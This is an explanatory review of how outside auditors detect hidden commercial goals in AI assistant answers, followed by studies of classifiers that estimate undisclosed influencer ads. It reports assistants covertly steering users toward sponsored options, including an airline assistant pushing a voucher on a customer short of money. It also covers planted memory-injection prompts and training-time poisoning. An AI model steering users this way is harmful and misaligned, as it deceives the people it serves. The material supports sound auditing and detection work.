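# Automatic detection by third parties of hidden commercial objectives in AI outputs

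## What an outside detector has to find, and how it is scored

An AI assistant has a hidden commercial objective when someone has paid for it, instructed it or trained it to steer users towards a product, brand or purchase, and the users do not know. For example, a customer tells an airline's chat assistant that money is extremely tight and asks whether to accept a $150 travel voucher or a $420 refund. The assistant strongly suggests the voucher because the airline has secretly told it to promote vouchers. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this exchange as one of 540 scenarios in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*. Without the secret instruction, the same model recommended the refund all 20 times they asked.

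The airline is the operator, the business that writes an AI model's instructions and deploys it to customers. The developer, which trained the model, is often a different company. A third party, or auditor, is anyone outside both companies who checks the model's outputs, such as a regulator, a researcher or the maker of a browser extension. An auditor who reads this customer's transcript sees a sympathetic recommendation but not the instruction or the 20 refunds.

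### How a commercial aim enters an answer

The airline put its aim in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of such prompts, describes them as product teams' main way of controlling an assistant and notes that companies rarely publish them. A sales goal can take up a single sentence of the prompt. The model then follows that goal throughout its answer, so the answer may not contain a separate advertisement for a detector to find.

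An operator can also let the model finish an honest answer and then insert an ad. Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search*, considered this for search engines that reply in prose, such as Microsoft Copilot and YouChat. They compared the result to product placement and native ads, which advertisers write to look like the content around them. The ad is a definite stretch of text, and the rest of the answer stays organic, meaning that nobody paid to influence it. That probably makes insertion the easiest method to detect.

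Promotion through word choice is harder to detect. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, drawing each from a list of candidates with probabilities attached. An operator can shift those probabilities towards a paying brand. If a hotel chain would normally come up in 30 of every 100 answers about where to stay, the shift might raise that to 40, and each of those 40 answers may read perfectly well.

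Training can build the aim into the model itself. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, name two deliberate methods: data poisoning (planting chosen examples in the training data) and covert fine-tuning (further training done in secret). The aim is then in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and there is no written instruction to leak. They also warn that similar behaviour can arise as an unintended side effect of training on human feedback.

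Finally, a company with no connection to the assistant can plant an instruction. Microsoft (2026) found websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the visitor's assistant with a pre-filled prompt. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores that instruction in its memory, its recommendations may be biased towards the company weeks later, even though neither the operator nor the developer was involved.

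### Promotion, exploitation and attribution

An auditor can check whether an answer contains promotional text, whether it misleads or exploits the user, and whether somebody set a goal that shaped it. A detector can do well on one of these checks and badly on another.

Whether a text is promotional depends mostly on its words. In December 2025, some ChatGPT users saw a suggestion to find a fitness class and connect the Peloton app in conversations unrelated to exercise. They took it for an advertisement, and a detector of promotional text would have been right to flag it. But an OpenAI manager said the suggestion had "no financial component" and was part of a test of app suggestions (TechSpot, 2025).

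To judge whether an answer misleads or exploits the user, an auditor has to know something about the user and the alternatives, as well as what the answer says. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models in situations where the user's interest conflicted with the company's. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product at almost twice the price in 83% of cases. A reader who sees only the recommendation, and not the cheaper product, can't tell that it was poor advice. Checking the facts isn't enough either, because an answer can mislead even when its product names, prices and links are all correct (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2025). The airline case is unusually clear because the customer's own message contains both sums, and the assistant uses his shortage of money as the reason to take the smaller one.

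Attribution means deciding whether a sales push came from a goal that someone set, and not from the model's own tendencies. This concerns a fact outside the text: a contract, an instruction or a training run either exists or does not, and the same sentence could appear in both cases. The text can only be evidence. Suppose an assistant with a secret goal would write a certain answer with probability *p*, and the same assistant without the goal would write it with probability *q*. Bayes' rule then gives

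odds of a goal after reading = odds of a goal before reading × *p*/*q*

In the hotel example, one answer that names the chain multiplies the odds of a hidden goal by 40/30, or about 1.3, which is weak evidence. If *p* equals *q*, no detector can learn anything from the answer. An operator who tells the assistant to sound like a neutral adviser is in effect trying to bring *p* close to *q*. The auditor also needs to know *q*, but usually does not. Jiang and colleagues could measure it because they controlled the system prompt and could run the model without the goal. They found that models sometimes push the same options with no goal set.

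Public disputes about suspected advertising are hard to settle from screenshots because the same text could come from hallucination, where a model makes things up, or from the developer's intent. *Beyond Accuracy* discusses ad-like ChatGPT output that an OpenAI engineer attributed to hallucination. The paper replies that it may be technically difficult to rule out that the developer intended it.

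In other cases, outsiders have the instruction but not the AI's answers. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) reported that the code of WhatsApp's help pages contained hidden instructions for an AI. If users had lost access to their phone and could not delete their account, the AI was not to recommend contacting any data protection authority. (Saltman's company, Redact, sells data-deletion software.) WhatsApp said that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot and had appeared on the pages because of a bug. The notes protected the company rather than selling anything, but the problem of evidence is the same. According to *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (The Hacker News, 2026), Redact read the notes but not the chatbot's replies, so it is unknown whether the chatbot ever followed the instructions.

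A visible disclosure such as "sponsored" or #ad settles the attribution question for the ad that carries it, but may not settle it for the advice nearby. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled drug ad raised the share of answers choosing that drug from 35% to 47.6%.

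### What different auditors can see

Some third parties have only a single answer to work with. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a consumer-protection body that reads the transcripts submitted with complaints but cannot put the customer's question to the assistant again. Customers are in much the same position, and they do badly. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had participants choose a book with the help of an assistant that promoted a randomly selected fifth of the catalogue. When the assistant was also instructed to conceal the promotion, participants' detection accuracy was below 10%.

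An auditor who can question the assistant freely can collect many answers, change one detail at a time and count the results. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) calls this black-box access, meaning that the auditor can only send queries and observe outputs. Outside researchers, civil society groups and ordinary users typically have this level of access, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026). Repetition helps a great deal in detecting small biases. If the hotel chain turns up in 40 of 100 independent answers, the evidence favours a true rate of 40% over one of 30% by nearly ten to one. The auditor still needs another source to establish that 30% is the normal rate, and even a proven excess does not show who caused it.

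Further access, to the system prompt, fits what *Access Denied* (2025) calls grey-box access, which covers some but not all of a system's inner workings. Vadlamani and colleagues place trusted independent auditors at this level, along with regulators, who may get more. In the airline case, reading the prompt would settle the attribution question. A prompt with no sign of the aim is less conclusive, since the aim could still have come from training, a later step that inserts ads, or something an outside company planted in the assistant's memory.

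White-box access lets an auditor inspect the model itself, including its weights and the internal activity they produce as it writes. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, code, documentation and results of internal tests. The developer's staff have most of this, but few outsiders do. Casper and colleagues conclude that both kinds of access allow substantially more scrutiny than queries alone. They also conclude that auditors should state which access they had, because readers need to know this to interpret the result properly.

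### Detectors and their scores

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, here "true case" and "innocent". Most classifiers compute a score for each item and flag everything above a chosen threshold. The simplest ones for text count words and learn from labelled examples how much each word should raise or lower the score. A fine-tuned detector is a language model that has already learned the general patterns of a language and is then trained further on labelled examples of what it should detect. It needs many such examples, and may learn their peculiarities along with what it is meant to detect. A zero-shot judge is a general language model, like those behind chatbots, that receives the text and a question about it, such as "Does this answer promote a product?" It is quick to set up and needs no labelled examples.

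To score any of them, researchers need ground truth, meaning reliable knowledge of which items were paid for or steered. Careful readers can label promotional text, with some disagreement, but for the reasons given above they cannot label payment. Researchers therefore look for an outside record of payment or create the cases themselves. Srivastav and colleagues induced the behaviour in ordinary models because answers to natural prompts come with no reliable labels. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) reports no known public dataset of real advertisements written by language models. Schmidt and colleagues built a collection of 11,303 answers from commercial search assistants and used GPT-4 to insert advertisements into 6,401 of them. Labels made this way are dependable, but a high score on such data does not show whether paying advertisers would write the same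 sort of advertisement.

The table below shows a detector's decisions on 100 items. The detector has the average error rates that Srivastav and colleagues measured for GPT-4.1 as a zero-shot judge across ten kinds of hidden intention, when they told the model which kind to look for.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 44 | 6 | 50 |
| Innocent items | 5 | 45 | 50 |
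| Total | 49 | 51 | 100 |

- **Prevalence** is the share of all items that are true cases: 50 of 100, or 50%.
- **Recall** is the share of true cases that the detector flags: 44 of 50, or 88%. The miss rate is the remaining 12%.
- **False positive rate** is the share of innocent items that it flags: 5 of 50, or 10%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are true cases: 44 of 49, or about 90%.
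- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 0.89 here. It is high only if both are high.
- **Accuracy** is the share of all decisions that are correct: 44 + 45 of 100, or 89%.

AUROC is calculated from the scores behind these decisions. Pairing every true case with every innocent item gives 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs, and AUROC is the share in which the true case has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 50%, a perfect ranking gives 100%, and a figure below 50% means the detector tends to rank innocent items above true ones. Because AUROC measures only the ranking, it does not depend on the threshold, and it does not measure how many false alarms an auditor would face at the threshold in use.

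If true cases become rarer but no harder or easier to recognise, precision and F1 fall, while recall, the false positive rate and AUROC stay the same. With 5 true cases among the 100 items, the same error rates would lower precision from 90% to about 32%.

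## Twitter: estimating undisclosed sponsorship in 100 million posts

Brands pay influencers, social media users with an audience, to post about their products. US rules require influencers to disclose the payment, for example with #ad, but many don't. As with a steered chatbot answer, no one can tell from the text alone whether a post was paid for.

Ershov, He and Seiler (2025), in *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?*, tried to count the hidden ads on Twitter (now X). They downloaded all 101.5 million posts from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned one of 268 brands by its account name. Of these, 773,393 carried a disclosure. The other 100.7 million were an unknown mixture of organic posts and hidden ads. They estimated from the wording of the posts alone that about 19 million were hidden ads, which would mean that influencers left 96% of their ads undisclosed.

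If the researchers missed a disclosure, they would wrongly count that ad as hidden. In an earlier version of the paper, Ershov, He and Seiler (2023) list what they accepted as disclosure: #ad, #sponsored and some 30 similar hashtags, a brand's name joined to a word such as "sponsored", and phrases such as "courtesy of" followed by the brand's account. #ad and #sponsored alone covered 86% of the disclosed ads. All the brands in the sample had more than 500,000 followers and at least ten disclosed ads in 2021. This excluded brands whose influencers never disclose ads, so the rate of non-disclosure among all advertisers may be higher.

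### Two substitutes for a clean sample

Ideally, a classifier for this task would learn from a large set of posts known to be hidden ads and another known to be organic, but neither set exists. Ershov and colleagues point out that only a regulator's investigations could reveal which unlabelled posts were paid for, and US enforcement has been too weak to produce such a record. They therefore used substitutes for both sets.

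The researchers used disclosed ads in place of hidden ones, which is common practice in the field according to *The Great Data Standoff* (2025), a paper on researchers' access to platform data. This works if influencers write both kinds of ad in the same way, and they might. Brands have a lot of control over the wording, and sample contracts list hashtags, terms and links that the influencer must include. Influencers also risk little by leaving out #ad, so they have no obvious need to disguise the rest of the post. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the US rules, has never fined an influencer, and the only brand it has fined is Teami, a seller of diet tea, which paid $1 million.

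Influencers choose which ads to label, and that choice may depend on the wording. Ershov and colleagues think disclosed ads most likely sound more commercial than hidden ones, because an influencer gains more by hiding an ad that could pass for an ordinary post. The classifier would then learn to detect blatant advertising, miss subtler ads and undercount hidden ones. They also note that influencers may not bother to label obvious ads, which would bias the count in the opposite direction. They cannot test either idea with their data.

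To find a substitute for organic posts, Ershov and colleagues removed filler words such as "and" and "to", then listed the 20 most common two-word phrases in the disclosed ads and in the undisclosed posts. The first list included "use code", "limited edition" and "available via". The second included "customer service", "last night" and "feel like", along with slang that the researchers had spelled out, such as "laugh out loud". It contained hardly any sales talk, which suggested that most undisclosed posts were organic. The researchers then kept every undisclosed post that had at least one phrase from the second list and none from the first. This gave them 3.78 million posts, just under 4% of the undisclosed total, to use as organic examples.

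The rule probably removes most hidden ads, but it also removes organic posts that happen to sound commercial. If an unpaid customer writes that a shop has a limited edition trainer in stock, the phrase "limited edition" keeps the post out of the organic examples. A classifier that has seen few organic posts like it will tend to mistake them for ads, which makes the estimate of hidden ads too high. Ershov and colleagues expect bias from their sample of ads as well as their organic sample. The bias from the ads pushes the estimate down, and nobody knows which of the two is larger.

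### Training and testing the classifier

Before training, Ershov and colleagues deleted #ad, #sponsored and all brand names from the posts. They also deleted the 40 phrases they had used to choose the organic examples, so that the classifier couldn't score well just by relearning that rule. This only partly solves the problem, because a post that contained "laugh out loud" probably uses other casual words too. They replaced each web address with "http", so the classifier could still use the presence of a link as a clue.

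The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree learns from a different random part of the data and classifies a post through a series of yes-or-no tests on its words. The researchers trained the forest on 618,079 disclosed ads and the same number of organic posts, then tested it on 155,314 more of each. It correctly classified 89.2% of the ads (its recall) and 91.8% of the organic posts, so its false positive rate was 8.2%. Its accuracy was 90.5% and its AUROC was 96.4%. Two other kinds of classifier had lower accuracies, 87.4% and 84.2%.

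These are good scores, but they measure how well the forest separates disclosed ads from unusually casual posts. Separating hidden ads from everything else people write about brands is a different and probably harder task, and no test set exists for it.

### Correcting the count

The researchers next ran the forest on the 97 million undisclosed posts that they had not set aside as organic examples. It flagged 24.0% as ads and classified the rest as organic. The forest makes mistakes in both directions, so the 24% is not yet an estimate of hidden ads. Even if Twitter had no hidden ads, the forest would flag about 8% of posts.

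The test results make it possible to correct for this. Let *o* be the true share of organic posts. The forest classifies 91.8% of organic posts as organic, and also 10.8% of ads, which are the ones it misses. The total share that it classifies as organic is therefore

0.918 × *o* + 0.108 × (1 − *o*) = 0.760

Solving for *o* gives

*o* = (0.760 − 0.108) / (0.918 − 0.108) = 0.804

(The rounded figures printed here give 0.805; the paper has 0.804.) So 19.6% of these posts are hidden ads, rather than 24%. Ershov and colleagues then added back the 3.78 million organic examples, which they assumed contained no ads. This lowered the share to 18.8% of all undisclosed posts, or 18.97 million. Adding the 773,393 disclosed ads gives a total of 19.74 million ads, 96.1% of them undisclosed.

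Epidemiologists have used the same correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, though Ershov and colleagues present it as one of their innovations and it may be new to research on influencers. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a survey in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error is so large partly because the researchers had only 32 people without HIV for estimating the false positive rate.

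The Twitter study's error rates have almost no random error, unlike the HIV study's, because they come from 155,314 test posts of each kind. But the HIV researchers knew from a more reliable laboratory test who had the virus, and the Twitter researchers had no equivalent. The formula is valid only if the error rates are the same for the test posts and the posts being counted. Machine learning researchers, who call the method Adjusted Classify and Count, have the same concern. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) explain that the method works well when each class looks the same in both sets of data, but that this is hard to achieve or verify. They tested six methods of estimating prevalence, including this one, and found none that coped with every kind of difference between the two sets.

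The false positive rate matters most here, because the organic test posts are so casual. If the forest flags 15% of ordinary organic posts instead of 8.2%, then hidden ads make up about 12% of the posts it was run on. At 20%, they make up about 6%. At 24%, the formula gives none, because false positives would account for every flag.

### How firm the 96% is

Ershov and colleagues knew about the problem with their organic examples and repeated the analysis with two other sets. The table shows the results.

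| Source of organic examples | Share of undisclosed posts estimated to be ads | Number of hidden ads | Share of all ads undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random undisclosed posts | 3.4% | 3.4 million | 81.7% |
| Posts with common casual phrases (main method) | 18.8% | 19.0 million | 96.1% |
| Posts that ChatGPT judged organic | 29.1% | 29.3 million | 97.4% |

The number of hidden ads varies almost ninefold, but the percentages in the last column stay close together because there are so few disclosed ads to compare with. When hidden ads make up 7% of undisclosed posts, they already outnumber disclosed ads by nine to one, so the last column shows 90%. Even ten million more hidden ads barely change that figure. The study therefore supports the claim that most ads were undisclosed much better than it supports any particular estimate of how many there were.

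Random undisclosed posts are representative, but some of them are hidden ads. A classifier that learns to treat these as organic should flag too few posts, so Ershov and colleagues call 82% a lower bound. The true figure could still be lower, because the 3.4% appears to be the share of posts flagged before any correction, and some of those posts are presumably organic. Even if there were no hidden ads on Twitter, the classifier would flag some posts, and the lower bound would be above zero. The correction can't fix this because it needs the false positive rate on organic posts. If the researchers measured that rate on a random sample of undisclosed posts, they would just get the overall flagging rate again, and the formula would always give zero hidden ads.

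For the ChatGPT check, Ershov and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to classify whether each of 50,000 undisclosed posts was more than 50% likely to be sponsored. It put 15,253 of them above that threshold. Running GPT-3.5 on all 100 million posts was not feasible, so they trained a second random forest on its labels. This forest reproduced the labels with only 71.4% accuracy. It also recognised only 83% of disclosed ads, compared with 89% for the main classifier.

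The two forests agreed on 69% of posts, which the researchers describe as high. But one flagged 24% of posts and the other 40%, and two classifiers flagging posts at random at those rates would agree on 55%. In any case, GPT-3.5 could judge only whether a post read like an advertisement, not whether somebody had paid for it.

Other checks used information the classifier had not seen. The classifier flagged fewer than 5% of very negative posts and 30–35% of very positive ones. This is what we would expect if it were finding paid posts, which are rarely negative, but delighted customers also write positive posts, so false alarms could produce the same pattern. Follower counts are perhaps better evidence, because brands pay for reach. Accounts behind the posts classified as organic had 14,506 followers on average, compared with 23,372 for suspected hidden ads and 59,723 for disclosed ads.

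No reply or independent replication appears to have been published by December 2026. *Marketing Science*, which published the final article under the heading *Frontiers*, offers the data files, so others could rerun the analysis. Collecting the posts again would be harder because Twitter closed its research interface in early 2023. Ershov and colleagues note that small sweeps by European regulators found non-disclosure rates of 50% to 80%, lower than their own.

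### Estimating a total and judging one post

Suppose the error rates are exactly right. The estimate of the total would then be sound, but an accusation against a single influencer would still be risky. Out of every 1,000 posts that the forest examined:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden ads | 175 | 21 | 196 |
| Organic posts | 66 | 738 | 804 |
| Total | 241 | 759 | 1,000 |

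Only 175 of the 241 flagged posts are ads, a precision of about 73%. On the test set, where half the posts were ads, precision was 91.6%. Across all 97 million posts, the forest would have wrongly flagged more than six million.

These mistakes do little harm to the total because the researchers know roughly how many there are. They can subtract 66 false alarms and add 21 missed ads without knowing which posts those are. But a regulator who wants to send a warning letter needs to know which posts were misclassified, so it can treat a flag only as a reason to look further, for example by asking the brand for its contracts. Raising the threshold would make each flag more reliable, but it would also miss more ads.

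Comparisons between brands fall in between. Ershov and colleagues report that the average brand's undisclosed share fell from 98.4% in 2014 to 94.4% in 2021, and that brands founded after 2000 disclosed less than older ones. But the forest's error rate may differ by brand. Unpaid customers of a department store probably write about discounts more often than those of a software company, and their posts would produce more false positives. When error rates differ between groups, Edwards and colleagues advise estimating them separately for each group. That would again require a clean sample of organic posts about each brand.

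People are not a reliable substitute for the classifier. Ershov and colleagues recruited active Twitter users through MTurk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them disclosed ads with the hashtags removed. They report that 34% of respondents could not correctly identify the posts as sponsored. The classifier missed only 10.8% of such ads, although it had trained on hundreds of thousands of similar ones. Every post in the human test was an ad, so respondents could have scored perfectly by calling everything an ad, and the test did not measure how often people mistake organic posts for ads.

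In an earlier trial, described in the 2023 version, ten workers judged each of ten ads. Only one worker recognised an ad for a Snickers recipe after the researchers had removed its label, and four failed to recognise a cereal ad that still began with #ad. The researchers decided against using such workers to label training data. Labelling 50,000 posts would also have cost $50,000, at ten cents a judgement and ten judgements a post.

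### Hidden ads that do not sound like ads

The method works least well on hidden ads that are worded less commercially than disclosed ones. Computer scientists call this kind of problem learning from positive and unlabelled data. Some true cases are labelled, in this case the disclosed ads, and everything else is unlabelled. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, explain that most methods assume the labelled cases are a random selection of all true cases. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) notes the same assumption in methods that estimate prevalence. Bekker and Davis also describe a situation in which true cases are less likely to be labelled the more they resemble false ones. This would happen if influencers disclosed their obvious ads and hid the subtle ones.

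In Ershov and Mitchell's model (*The Effects of Advertising Disclosure Regulations on Social Media*, 2021), followers judge from a post's wording whether it is likely to be paid for, and engage less with posts they suspect. An ad that sounds like an ordinary post therefore has more engagement to lose from a label, which gives the poster a motive to leave the label off.

The correction does not solve this, because it uses the forest's recall on disclosed ads. Suppose the forest catches only half of the hidden ads, instead of 89.2%, and its false positive rate is still 8.2%. Hidden ads would then have to make up about 38% of the posts, nearly twice the published estimate, for the forest to flag 24% of posts, as the researchers observed. Researchers cannot distinguish this case from the published one using the flags alone. As Bekker and Davis explain, estimating the share of true cases from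 such data always requires a further assumption.

A brand could exploit this by asking influencers to write as ordinary customers do, with no discount code, no link and no mention of a limited edition. Imagine that half of all the posts were ads of this kind, and that the forest flagged them no more often than organic posts. It would classify 91.8% of all posts as organic, and the formula would give

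(0.918 − 0.108) / (0.918 − 0.108) = 1

The estimate would be that every post was organic, even though half were ads. Leaving out codes and links to disguise the ads would lose the brand some sales, because they help turn readers into buyers. Ershov and colleagues rely on this incentive when they assume that hidden and disclosed ads use the same language, since a brand pays for a post to sell something and wants wording that does so.

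## Instagram and RedNote: classifiers checked against human labels

The Twitter researchers had no examples of hidden ads, so they could not test whether hidden ads are worded like disclosed ones. Researchers studying Instagram and RedNote, a Chinese platform known for product recommendations, asked people to label posts that looked like hidden ads. These labels are readers' judgements, not proof of payment, but researchers can use them to estimate how many hidden ads a detector misses.

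### Checking flagged posts by hand

For an early study, *Characterising and Detecting Sponsored Influencer Posts on Instagram* (2020), Zarei, Ibosiola and colleagues followed about 12,000 accounts that had used hashtags such as #ad, #sponsored and #giveaway. Like the Twitter researchers, they used disclosed ads as their examples of advertising. They trained a neural network on nearly 7,000 of these and the same number of posts without a disclosure. The network used each post's caption, hashtags, and numbers of likes and comments, along with account details such as the biography and follower count. It classified 89% of test posts correctly, compared with 84% for a random forest.

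The paper's description of text preparation does not mention removing #ad and similar hashtags. If the researchers left them in, these hashtags could account for part of the network's 89%.

Zarei and colleagues then ran the network on nearly 20,000 other undisclosed posts, and it flagged 17.7% of them. It flagged 4.3% of posts from accounts with more than a million followers and 24% from accounts with 10,000 to 100,000. The researchers checked half of the flagged posts by hand. They confirmed 81% as promotions, rejected 11% and could not decide about the other 8%.

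The 81% is an estimate of precision, and it is higher than expected from the test scores. Those scores imply that the network flagged roughly 9–12% of the undisclosed test posts, and each of those flags counted as an error. At that rate, about half of the later flags should have been false alarms. Many of the supposed errors were probably hidden ads. The researchers may also have been lenient when they checked the flags, because they confirmed only that an influencer was promoting a product, which an unpaid fan can do too. They checked only flagged posts, so they could not tell how many ads the network had missed.

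### Testing detectors on hidden ads

To measure how many ads a detector misses, people have to label posts without knowing which ones it flagged. Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues (2024) did this in *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram*, a study of a million posts by 400 influencers in the US, Brazil, Germany and the Netherlands. For each country, they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, to separate disclosed ads from random undisclosed posts using only the captions, with the disclosures deleted. On further posts of the same two kinds, the US detector had 89% recall and 86% precision.

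Fifteen master's students in law and technology then labelled 1,210 US posts, half of them disclosed ads and half posts without a disclosure. Three students read each caption, and the majority decided the label. They judged 224 of the posts without a disclosure, about 37%, to be ads. The detector found 151 of these, or 67%.

The fall in recall from 89% to 67% suggests that hidden ads are harder to recognise than disclosed ones, as the Twitter researchers suspected. If their classifier also caught only 67% of hidden ads, and their false positive rate was correct, their estimate that 19.6% of the posts they examined were hidden ads would rise to about 27%. Even 67% may be too high. The students read the same captions as the detector, so they probably did not count a post among the 224 ads if its caption gave no sign of payment.

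An earlier experiment had a much worse result. In *Closing the Loop*, Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the same version of BERT on US posts from before 2022 and tested it on 2022 posts labelled by four people. The model found only 10.9% of the undisclosed ads, while a simpler classifier that counted words and phrases found 28.7%. They trained on two undisclosed posts for every ad, rather than one, which tends to make a detector flag fewer posts as ads, and they tested on newer posts than they trained on. Nobody has tested which difference mattered most, so neither 67% nor 11% reliably predicts how such a detector would perform elsewhere.

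The 2023 experiment also included GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. The researchers gave it a few examples and told it to favour "sponsored" when uncertain. It found 89% of the undisclosed ads, but its other scores imply that it also flagged nearly half of the posts that the annotators judged not to be ads.

In the four-country study, Bertaglia and colleagues ran their detectors on every undisclosed post and flagged 123,600. If all the flags were right, 78% of the ads in their collection would be undisclosed. They did not correct this count for errors, and the US figures are inconsistent. If 37% of undisclosed posts are ads and the detector finds 67% of them, it should flag at least 25% of undisclosed posts, but it flagged less than 14%. Perhaps the labelled posts were not typical of the rest.

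The differences between countries are more encouraging. German courts have heard many cases about undisclosed influencer advertising, and the German influencers disclosed 16.4% of their posts as ads. The detector flagged another 4.6%. Influencers in the other three countries disclosed about 1–2% of their posts, and the detectors flagged another 12–15%. Working detectors would produce this pattern if influencers advertised about equally often everywhere but Germans disclosed more. Part of the difference may come from the German detector, which flagged posts less readily than the others.

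### When the annotators disagree

Before the main labelling, all fifteen students labelled the same 100 posts. They agreed unanimously on 58% of them. This figure makes the disagreement look worse than it was, because a single dissenter among fifteen is enough to break unanimity. Researchers therefore also report Krippendorff's alpha, which compares pairs of labels and allows for lucky agreement:

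alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if the annotators always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. It was 0.74 for the fifteen students and 0.53 for the four annotators in the 2023 experiment, who all agreed on 52% of posts.

Annotators disagree partly because it is unclear what counts as an ad. Under the 2023 experiment's instructions, free products counted as payment, but influencers promoting their own YouTube channels did not count as advertising. The RedNote study described below counts only money from a brand as payment. A post about a free lipstick could therefore be a hidden ad in one dataset but not in the other. Even with an agreed definition, annotators disagree because they have to guess whether a post was paid for.

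Mistaken labels make a good detector look worse than it is. Suppose 120 of 1,000 posts are ads, and the annotators miss 12 of them and wrongly label 26 other posts as ads. They have then labelled 134 posts as ads. A perfect detector would flag the 120 real ads, but only 108 of these would match the labels. Its precision would appear to be 90%, its recall 81% and its F1 0.85.

Taking a majority vote helps when annotators make different mistakes, but not when most of them miss the same subtle ad. If the detector misses that ad too, the researchers count its decision as correct, which inflates its score. This is a real risk here because people and classifiers look for many of the same signs, such as discount codes and sales talk. Without records of payment, researchers cannot tell whether errors in the labels make a detector's score too low or too high.

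Researchers also have few labelled hidden ads. In *InstaSynth*, Bertaglia, Heisig and colleagues (2024) tried to produce more by having ChatGPT write Instagram captions. Individual captions could look realistic, but as a set they were less varied than real ones. They also found that making captions more realistic could conflict with making them useful for training a detector.

### Can ChatGPT help the annotators?

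The 2023 experiment mainly tested whether an AI's explanations would help people label posts more consistently. Eleven volunteers, including four legal experts, labelled 200 Instagram posts. Some saw only the captions. Others also saw the words GPT-3.5 had picked out as important and a short explanation, for example that a discount code indicated a partnership. Four volunteers labelled the posts both ways.

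Bertaglia and colleagues found that annotators agreed unanimously on about 55% of posts when they had the explanations, 8 percentage points more than without them. Alpha also rose, by about 16% of its original value. But people who read the same explanation are likely to agree more often even if it is wrong.

Among the four volunteers who labelled posts both with and without explanations, the majority label matched GPT-3.5's classification on 78.5% of posts without them and 87% with them. The share of posts they labelled as sponsored hardly changed, rising from 53.1% to 54.5%, so the volunteers seem to have changed their minds about particular posts to match the model.

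The correct label was known only for the openly disclosed ads. Volunteers labelled 90.6% of these correctly without explanations and 93.8% with them, so some people still overlooked a disclosure that the explanation had highlighted. The explanations made the labels more consistent, but the experiment could not show whether they helped people recognise hidden ads.

### RedNote: separating ads from honest recommendations

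Many RedNote users recommend products without being paid, so a detector that flags every enthusiastic product post would be useless. In *CHASM*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a dataset to test whether detectors make this mistake. They collected posts in September and October 2024 using three new accounts with no browsing history, so that past activity would not affect what the platform showed them. They kept the text, images and comments, and removed posts that carried an advertising label.

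The dataset has 4,992 posts. Annotators judged 612 (12.3%) to be covert ads. In another 1,127, people share their experience of a product with no apparent intention to advertise it. These are hard negatives, meaning innocent posts that are easy to mistake for covert ads. The Twitter researchers, by contrast, chose unusually casual posts as their organic examples.

Five students who used RedNote regularly labelled the posts. One student first decided whether a post concerned a product or service, and nobody else checked the posts excluded at this step. Three students then voted on whether each remaining post was a covert ad. They looked for signs of an ad such as prices, purchase links, exaggerated praise and a focus on a single brand. A casual tone, criticism of the product and comparisons between competing brands were among the signs of an honest post.

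The students' initial agreement was moderate, at 0.65 on Fleiss' kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. Voting improved the labels. Accuracy on 50 test questions that the researchers had already answered rose from 78% with one annotator to 94% with the full procedure. But the researchers' answers were also judgements, made without evidence from the brands.

Zheng and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, as judges, first zero-shot and then with an example of each kind of post in the prompt. They then fine-tuned two of the smaller models on the dataset. The table gives the reported scores for three models. The last two columns show what these scores would mean for the full dataset of 612 ads and 4,380 other posts.

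| Model and method | Recall | Precision | F1 | Ads found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 83.6% | 46.4% | 0.597 | 512 | 591 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, zero-shot | 92.1% | 27.3% | 0.422 | 564 | 1,501 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with examples | 98.4% | 36.4% | 0.531 | 602 | 1,052 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, zero-shot | 37.8% | 47.3% | 0.421 | 231 | 258 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 73.2% | 78.3% | 0.756 | 448 | 124 |

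GPT-4o had the highest reported zero-shot F1. The precision and recall reported for DeepSeek-V3 give an F1 of 0.61, but the paper lists 0.571, so at least one of those figures must be wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed very few ads, but nearly three in four of the posts it flagged were not ads.

The wording of the prompt may explain some of these false alarms. Zheng and colleagues told the models to answer "1" if a post contained "persuasive content encouraging shopping", which a happy customer's post may well contain. But adding the annotators' guidelines to the prompt raised GPT-4o's precision only to 48.2% and lowered its recall to 67.2%. The models apparently applied the guidelines poorly, at least without many labelled examples.

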